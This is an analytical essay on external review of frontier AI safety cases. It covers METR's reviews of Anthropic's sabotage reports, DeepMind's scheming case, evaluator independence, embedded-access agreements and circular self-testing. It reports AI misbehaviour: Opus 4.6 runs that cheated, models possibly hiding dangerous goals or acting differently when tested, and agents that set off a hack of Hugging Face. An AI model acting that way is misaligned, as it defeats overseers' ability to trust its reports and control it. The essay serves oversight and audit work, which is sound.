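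Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the case by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision that could lead to severe harm, and they found important gaps. The review is less damaging if DeepMind was only doing research, because the company never set out to provide some of what was missing, such as numerical risk targets. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field. They found gaps in the argument but did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

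DeepMind had itself noted at least nine of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, including that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It said these doubts were important but that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. A developer has to do both, as well as write the doubt down, before it can count as a residual doubt.

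Surprisingly, the team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the later findings, and they made it clear that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety engineering noticed more. With closer contact with DeepMind, the team might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks reconstructing them. When the reviewers reread their early notes at the end, they found significant points that they had never developed in the structured stage. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability may be partial. So a thorough method doesn't guarantee that reviewers will follow up on everything they notice.

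### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR worked from Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first report, a pilot published in 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal team's review of it, and samples of test data, and set up a shared channel where METR could discuss them with staff.

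METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment would rest on. One was that the company had shared everything essential for judging the models' most dangerous abilities. METR asked for more detail in five areas and received permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

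Anthropic at first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure of a kind that could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found the mistake by reading the report carefully, because its writers were misinformed about the company's training.

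METR raised other objections from careful reading alone. Anthropic had cited the fact that hostile prompts could trick Opus 4 as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought the two were almost unrelated. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of them, so the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

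For each main claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence adequately, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the conclusion, and critical if it was likely to change the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either of the sabotage reports it reviewed.

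### The March 2026 review

The second report covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent it to METR on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) therefore has two versions, which together show what the review changed. METR recommends the earlier version because it covers Anthropic's original report.

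| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning in the first report | Reasoning in the revised report | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to have given it dangerous goals. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agreed, then agreed |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals. | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agreed |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Significant issues | Significant issues | Uncertain |
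| Its limited abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult. | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agreed |

METR objected to the first claim, saying that Anthropic had mostly considered one stage of training, although dangerous goals could also arise in others. It dropped the objection after the revision. In total, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its second version.

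The uncertainty about the third claim weakens the second, because finding no evidence of dangerous goals supports their absence only if the assessment would probably have found them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assessment finds nothing 95% of the time when a model has no such goals. If it would also find nothing 5% of the time when the model has them, a clean result scores 0.9 on Rushby's measure. If the model could hide them half the time, the score falls to about 0.31. METR agreed that the assessment had found nothing, but not that this gave strong assurance.

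Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought it might have missed more serious kinds too. In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

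METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. In March, METR worried that following up with the five who had given different answers might have put pressure on them, but said it was very uncertain how much this mattered. METR examined the survey again in May, as part of its review of the section on automated research. Its main complaint then was that the lowest answer on the form was "below 50%". METR reported this flaw, the survey's most serious, only in May, probably because it had by then seen the questions.

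Anthropic also told METR privately that a fault in one of its experiments on a worrying ability had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR sensibly became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the report's other experiments.

### Redactions and private answers

Both times, Anthropic asked METR to judge the passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether it had given the right reasons, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic publish a summary of some redacted details about how the models differed from earlier ones, and Anthropic added one.

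The 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside.

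Private answers are harder for outsiders to assess than redactions, because they leave no visible gap in the text. In 2026, Anthropic answered questions on more than two dozen points, and METR withdrew three objections because of what it learned. Anthropic added one of the three explanations to its revised report. METR's review briefly describes the other two, but people who read only Anthropic's report would not know that METR had raised those objections.

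Anthropic also had a veto over publication of the 2026 review, as it would again in May. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was of a minor point about training, which METR reworded to reveal less.

### What METR's agreement rested on

In 2026, as in 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it wrote that its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or any dramatic new display of ability.

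How strongly those weeks support a claim of safety depends on the danger. A model that was far more capable than Anthropic believed would probably have surprised somebody, and a crude, frequent fault would have come to light. To use invented numbers, if a quiet few weeks have a probability of 0.99 for a safe model and 0.3 for one with a fault of that kind, they score about 0.53 as evidence of safety on Rushby's measure. But Anthropic defines sabotage as contributing to a *later* catastrophe, and several of the eight routes it considered lie within AI developers themselves. If a model intent on sabotage also had a 0.9 probability of a quiet first few weeks, the score would be about 0.05.

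These weeks, like the months of use that METR cited in May, came too late to help with the release. A board could instead use experience with earlier models, as Anthropic did when it argued that Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5. METR thought the two models differed too much for this to give strong assurance.

METR's agreement also depended on Anthropic's honesty. In 2025, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had effectively used to train Opus 4 than earlier models, although the safety argument relied partly on continuity between the models. When it published that review, METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic's response to the error about training pressure is reassuring on this point, because it investigated the question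 and reported an answer that counted against its own case. But METR's discovery of the error still depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate.

### Other reviews

Most outside work on frontier models consists of testing the models rather than reviewing the developer's argument. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. As a check on its own tests, it keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares results on these with results on the rest, to detect whether a model has seen the questions before. It has also reported on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Under its rules, developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable findings, and it publishes corrections when it finds mistakes or changes its mind.

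Anthropic has kept some of the arrangements from its pilot. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when that report came out, as noted by thezvi, who thought it should at least request one next time. METR later reviewed two parts of the August report, but not the section on biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its filters.

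### How many flaws do reviewers miss?

Reviewers were good at finding flaws in the text: undefined terms, a top claim broader than the argument for it, and evidence that supported less than the developer thought. Finding most of these took expertise and time but no special access. With access to staff, METR also found a false statement about training.

A reviewer who relies on a developer's documents and answers is unlikely to find something the developer doesn't know. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms throughout both of METR's sabotage reviews. METR was reviewing a different risk, but even a reviewer of the biological section could have read it all and questioned its authors without learning of the gap, because they had not considered those platforms. Someone would have had to inspect the platforms directly. A developer that lied consistently would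 pose a similar problem, since METR's main defence against this was a single interview.

None of these reviews shows how many flaws the reviewers missed. METR found fewer issues in the revised reports because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues it knew about, so the drop doesn't show how many it didn't know about. But there are ways to estimate this number.

One way to estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed is to compare the lists of reviewers who worked separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 4 of the first's 10, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all flaws, her 8 imply a total of about 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each made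 such a list at the start, so they could have tried this. But the method assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the estimate is too low.

The other way is to insert errors in a safety case and give it to reviewers who don't know what the errors are. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for AI safety cases. A trial would need many errors to be informative. If reviewers found 14 of 20, their observed detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR made a related recommendation in 2026, that Anthropic deliberately test several of its internal review processes.

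In its 2025 report, Anthropic cited tests of model audits in which its researchers had trained a hidden flaw into a model and auditors had found it. METR was not very impressed, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was little evidence that auditors could find subtle or rare problems. Anyone who plants flaws in a safety case will face the same difficulty. Undefined terms and arithmetic slips are easy to insert and easy to catch, while a forgotten platform is hard to plant because the flaw is an omission.

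## Independence of reviewers and who checks them

A reviewer who notices a forgotten platform must also be willing and free to report it. People call such a reviewer independent, but the word can mean several things.

### Kinds of independence

Suppose the board responsible for the chat assistant wants an independent reviewer. It could ask about any of these:

- Money: whether her income depends on what she concludes.
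- Appointment and dismissal: whether the developer chose her and can get rid of her.
- Access to information: whether she can look for herself or sees only what the developer shows her.
- Freedom to publish: whether the developer can stop or edit her report.
- Difference of method: whether her tests, assumptions and training differ from the developer's.

Reviewers often have some but not all of the freedom to criticise, access to evidence and financial independence they need. The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case could criticise it freely but had little to read beyond a published paper. A company's internal auditor may see almost everything but depend on the company for a salary. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which are units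 of model use. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. So the companies give METR something valuable even though they don't pay it.

A reviewer who gains one kind of independence can also lose another. For example, a developer that lets her read its trade secrets has a reason to control what she publishes. More of one kind also won't make up for too little of another, since a reviewer with a guaranteed income may still miss the same problems the developer misses.

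### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct.

The Ministry of Defence's project team commissioned the Nimrod's safety case from BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, and brought in QinetiQ, a defence research company, as independent adviser. BAE wrote the case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the danger from the duct, and that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The aircraft had been flying for some thirty years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the case as paperwork.

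At a two-day meeting in August and September 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. It had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, often with only a vague recommendation for more work. QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports and sent a poorly briefed representative, but it later signed off the work. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and had not read the reports carefully.

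QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, could have had the reports, and was free to object, although it depended on the project team for business. But it failed to read the case. An adviser who signs without reading is about as likely to sign a bad case as a good one, so the signature scores close to zero as evidence on Rushby's measure.

Another organisation that relied on QinetiQ's signature would have added nothing. An accreditor who checked QinetiQ's qualifications would probably have been impressed. But anyone who opened the reports and counted the open hazards would soon have seen that the case was unfinished. Finding the duct would have taken more than reading the reports, perhaps an engineer who walked round the aircraft asking where spilled fuel would go.

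### The Boeing 737 MAX

The people who checked the 737 MAX knew the aircraft well, but they worked for its manufacturer, Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, and American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and decided their careers. In a 2016 company survey, later published by a committee of the House of Representatives, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

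Delegation has a reasonable purpose, since a manufacturer's engineers understand the design better than most outsiders could. But the FAA delegated more as the MAX project went on. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing first designed MCAS, the automatic system involved in both crashes, to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system could work at low speeds. One faulty sensor could activate the system. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers didn't, and Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation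 within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The House committee found that several of the employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

The check that failed was the reassessment of MCAS after Boeing made it more powerful. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

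Regulators abroad, including the European Union's, already provided another layer of checking. They had also approved the aircraft, but they relied heavily on the FAA's work, as their agreements with it encouraged. After the crashes, the European agency carried out its own review and test flights and asked for further changes. An extra layer might have caught the flaw in time if it had gathered its own evidence, for example by putting airline pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and barred manufacturers from interfering with them.

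### Who checks the certifier?

Many industries have a standing system of accreditation, in which assessors check certifiers by reading some of their files and watching them work. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which stops certifiers from shopping around for a lenient accreditor. That body may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it accredits. The accreditation bodies also evaluate each other. About every four years, a team drawn from several of them visits each body, and one that does badly can lose the others' recognition.

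Anthropic is at the end of one such chain of checks. In January 2025, it announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system against ISO 42001, an international standard. An American accreditation board accredits Schellman, and the board's counterparts abroad evaluate the board. The certificate covers how the company organises its AI management. It doesn't cover the kind of claim a safety case has to support, such as whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

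At the last link, the visiting team reads files and watches assessors at work. This evidence would count for something even if the visitors' own body had never been evaluated. The link therefore doesn't rest only on the French and German accreditors vouching for each other, which looks like the circle Sextus Empiricus complained about.

The value of mutual evaluation depends on how often the visitors fail a bad accreditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they pass a good accreditor 95% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A pass then scores (0.95 − 0.40) / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41, on Rushby's measure. If they go easy on a colleague who will evaluate them next year, and pass bad accreditors 85% of the time, the score falls to about 0.06. Members also have some reason to be strict, because a lax member makes everyone's certificates worth less. Mutual evaluation is therefore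 useful if the visitors collect evidence and are willing to fail someone, and close to worthless otherwise. It is also poor at finding mistakes in the standards, since every member works from the same ones.

Even honest evaluators can rely on evidence that is several steps removed from whether a product is safe. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before they took place. An accreditor checking TÜV Rheinland could have read all of its file on PIP and found nothing wrong. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits.

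### Anthropic's three tiers

AI has no comparable chain for safety cases, and until recently outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, partly because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

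In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised outsiders "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, according to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages from their reports, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access.

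Only METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged material. It also withholds model architecture by default, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share this when there is a strong reason. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

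SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which has the most serious known omission and in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

Accenture is a strange choice for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of the consulting firm, which is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion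 a year, so $1 billion from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue over that period. The staff who do the evaluations may depend on the contract much more, and Accenture has other reasons to want Anthropic to do well because it has built so much of its work on Claude. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but says neither source exists yet.

### OpenAI's four pilots

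On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

| Reviewer and host | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto |
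| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can interview | Redactions; a special rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | OpenAI decides each request for more | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
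| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed | Redactions |

Goodfire's work is harder to call a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the main audience. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Under its special rule, Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of one employee's mistaken gossip, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over the publication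 of facts for which there is no other evidence.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms, which cover at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results about any such model, although these are the models that most worry Apollo. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's work could therefore help establish a safety case for that committee without establishing it for the public.

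Many researchers had expected more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Transluce itself says its access is not employee-like. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for an earlier outside investigation before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

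### Disclosing the limits of a review

Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Apollo considers it essential. Transluce has a similar right, and will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

The right to complain about redactions makes a reviewer's silence about them informative. If she isn't allowed to complain, silence is equally likely whether the redactions were trivial or removed the most important evidence, so it scores zero on Rushby's measure. If she may complain, and would do so in nine out of ten serious cases and never in trivial ones, silence scores (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.82, as evidence that nothing important is missing.

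In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

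Readers of the November report know that there is a large gap but can't tell what it contains. METR found that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. He may well be right, but the public still has to rely on METR's word. The right to disclose also helps only with limits the reviewer knows about. If a developer never mentions a platform, the reviewer can't report that she was unable to inspect it.

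### Objections to the access agreements

Developers choose their own reviewers, which critics regard as the main weakness. Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and can set different terms for each. OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of some teams, although Transluce lists the grounds as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

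There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied pollution audits of 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories also reduced their pollution. The second team was a higher-order check, and it worked without a third team to check it.

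The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether the pooled money, the random assignment or the repeated measurements produced most of the improvement. Its methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent teams may disagree about a model's hidden goals, and there are few qualified AI evaluators to select from at random. Pooled funding doesn't have these problems, and Anthropic says it would prefer that arrangement.

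A developer can also withdraw access or not offer it next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted,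 edited and redacted the report.

METR's later conduct provides some reassurance. KSL reports that in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that the company's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator afraid of losing its access might have put this more softly. But nobody outside can compare the published text with what METR would have written if it had nothing to lose. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators asking for protection from retaliation. Evaluators would also have less to fear if a developer signed a contract guaranteeing them access for several years.

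The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the reviewers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in large, rotating teams. METR and Redwood's investigation involved so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If reviewers and developers use similar models for this work, both may miss the same problems.

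A team of six can find common problems in a company's incident records by reading a random sample, provided that the developer doesn't pick the sample and the team recognises a problem when it sees one. If 1% of the records contained a serious problem, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%. Rare problems need a targeted search, for which the team depends on tips from employees.

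Finally, evaluators and developers often know each other. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Developers can reply that anyone who knows enough about frontier models has probably worked with the people who build them, and that a complete stranger would miss more. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which deal with jobs and money better than with friendship. Rotating evaluators, as bank regulators do, would help with that, though each new team would need time to learn how the developer works.

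### Proposed levels of assurance

Since these arrangements vary so much, readers need a way to tell how much assurance a given review provides. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of the company's information without verifying it, roughly as in the best recent practice. Higher levels require deeper access, attention to the company as a whole, and less reliance on its honesty. At level 4, verification is continuous and would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors.

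They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need methods that nobody has fully worked out. METR said in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them, which would rule out level 4 for that review. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic should make deception harder, but Anthropic still controls the systems that METR searches.

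An audit's level describes how the audit was done, not what it found, so a dangerous model could receive a level 3 audit and a harmless one a level 1 audit. Someone also has to decide whether an audit deserves its level, and if the auditor decides, the level is only as reliable as the auditor's word.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an outsider for this. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Unlike any of the current evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI, those experts would be appointed and dismissed independently of the developer.

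A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the Act, goes further. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

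The EU AI Act provides for outside certifiers, called notified bodies, for some "high-risk" uses, such as certain systems that identify people by their faces. These bodies must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and a national authority must approve and monitor them. For most other high-risk uses, developers can assess their own systems.

The United States' main national commitment to outside review of frontier models is a pledge. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Indian Express notes that it doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews.

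In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can meet this requirement by saying so.

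## What a developer's or an AI's own assurance can support

A developer that hires no outside reviewer can still declare its safety case sound and offer the results of its own tests as evidence that the tests work. Philosophers have debated a small-scale version of this reasoning for about 25 years.

### The fuel gauge

In an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches her belief, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does this at many fuel levels without ever looking in the tank, concludes each time that the gauge was right, and infers that it is reliable.

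Vogel called this bootstrapping. Alston had already discussed the same fault in the 1980s as epistemic circularity, which occurs when someone has to rely on a source to accept the premises of an argument that the source is reliable. Roxanne's argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because none of its premises states that the gauge is reliable. But Alston pointed out that a fortune-teller could vouch for a crystal ball in the same way.

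Bootstrapping is a difficulty for Alston's own reply to the regress argument, which allows a reviewer to be justified in her verdict without first being justified in trusting herself. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any view of this kind makes it too easy to learn that one is reliable. The reviewer could check her forty verdicts using the same judgement that produced them, count all forty as correct, and conclude that she is reliable.

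Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong. Some would say she can't learn anything from the gauge until she has a reason to trust it. That requirement blocks her reasoning, but it also brings back premise 3 and with it the regress. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that people must either tolerate some bootstrapping or become sceptics, and he preferred the bootstrapping.

Michael Titelbaum objected in 2010 that the test itself is a "no-lose investigation". If the gauge were stuck at full, Roxanne would still believe each time that the tank was full and record another success. A perfect record is certain whether or not the gauge works, so the record scores (1 − 1) / (1 + 1), or zero, on Rushby's measure.

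Jonathan Weisberg, also in 2010, objected to feeding conclusions back into an argument as if they were new evidence. Suppose Roxanne should be 90% confident in any one reading. If she treats each reading as certain instead, she will conclude after ten readings that the gauge was right all ten times. But if the gauge's errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A board doesn't need to decide what knowledge requires before refusing to count a test that could not have failed. It should still give some weight to a self-check that could have failed. If Roxanne's fuel gauge rose from a quarter to full while she was driving on the motorway, its readings alone would show that it was broken. Readings without such a jump are therefore slight evidence that the gauge works, although a gauge that always read a little too high would also produce them.

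### Tests and monitors that vouch for themselves

Suppose the chat assistant's developer replaces its volunteers with an automatic test suite that labels each model "harmless" or "helpful to attackers". So far it has labelled twelve models harmless. The developer reports that the suite has a perfect record, since all twelve models were harmless. But if its only evidence that they were harmless is the suite's own labels, a suite that labelled every model harmless would have the same record. The developer needs some models whose abilities it knows about independently of the suite. It could run volunteer trials on a few of the twelve, or deliberately train a model to be good at attacks and see whether the suite labels it "helpful to attackers".

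Real circularity is often harder to spot. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes circularity in its checklist of defeaters and gives the example of a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability the test is supposed to rule out. For instance, designers who thought that no model could keep up an attack for more than an hour might end every exercise after an hour, and the resulting low scores would seem to confirm their assumption.

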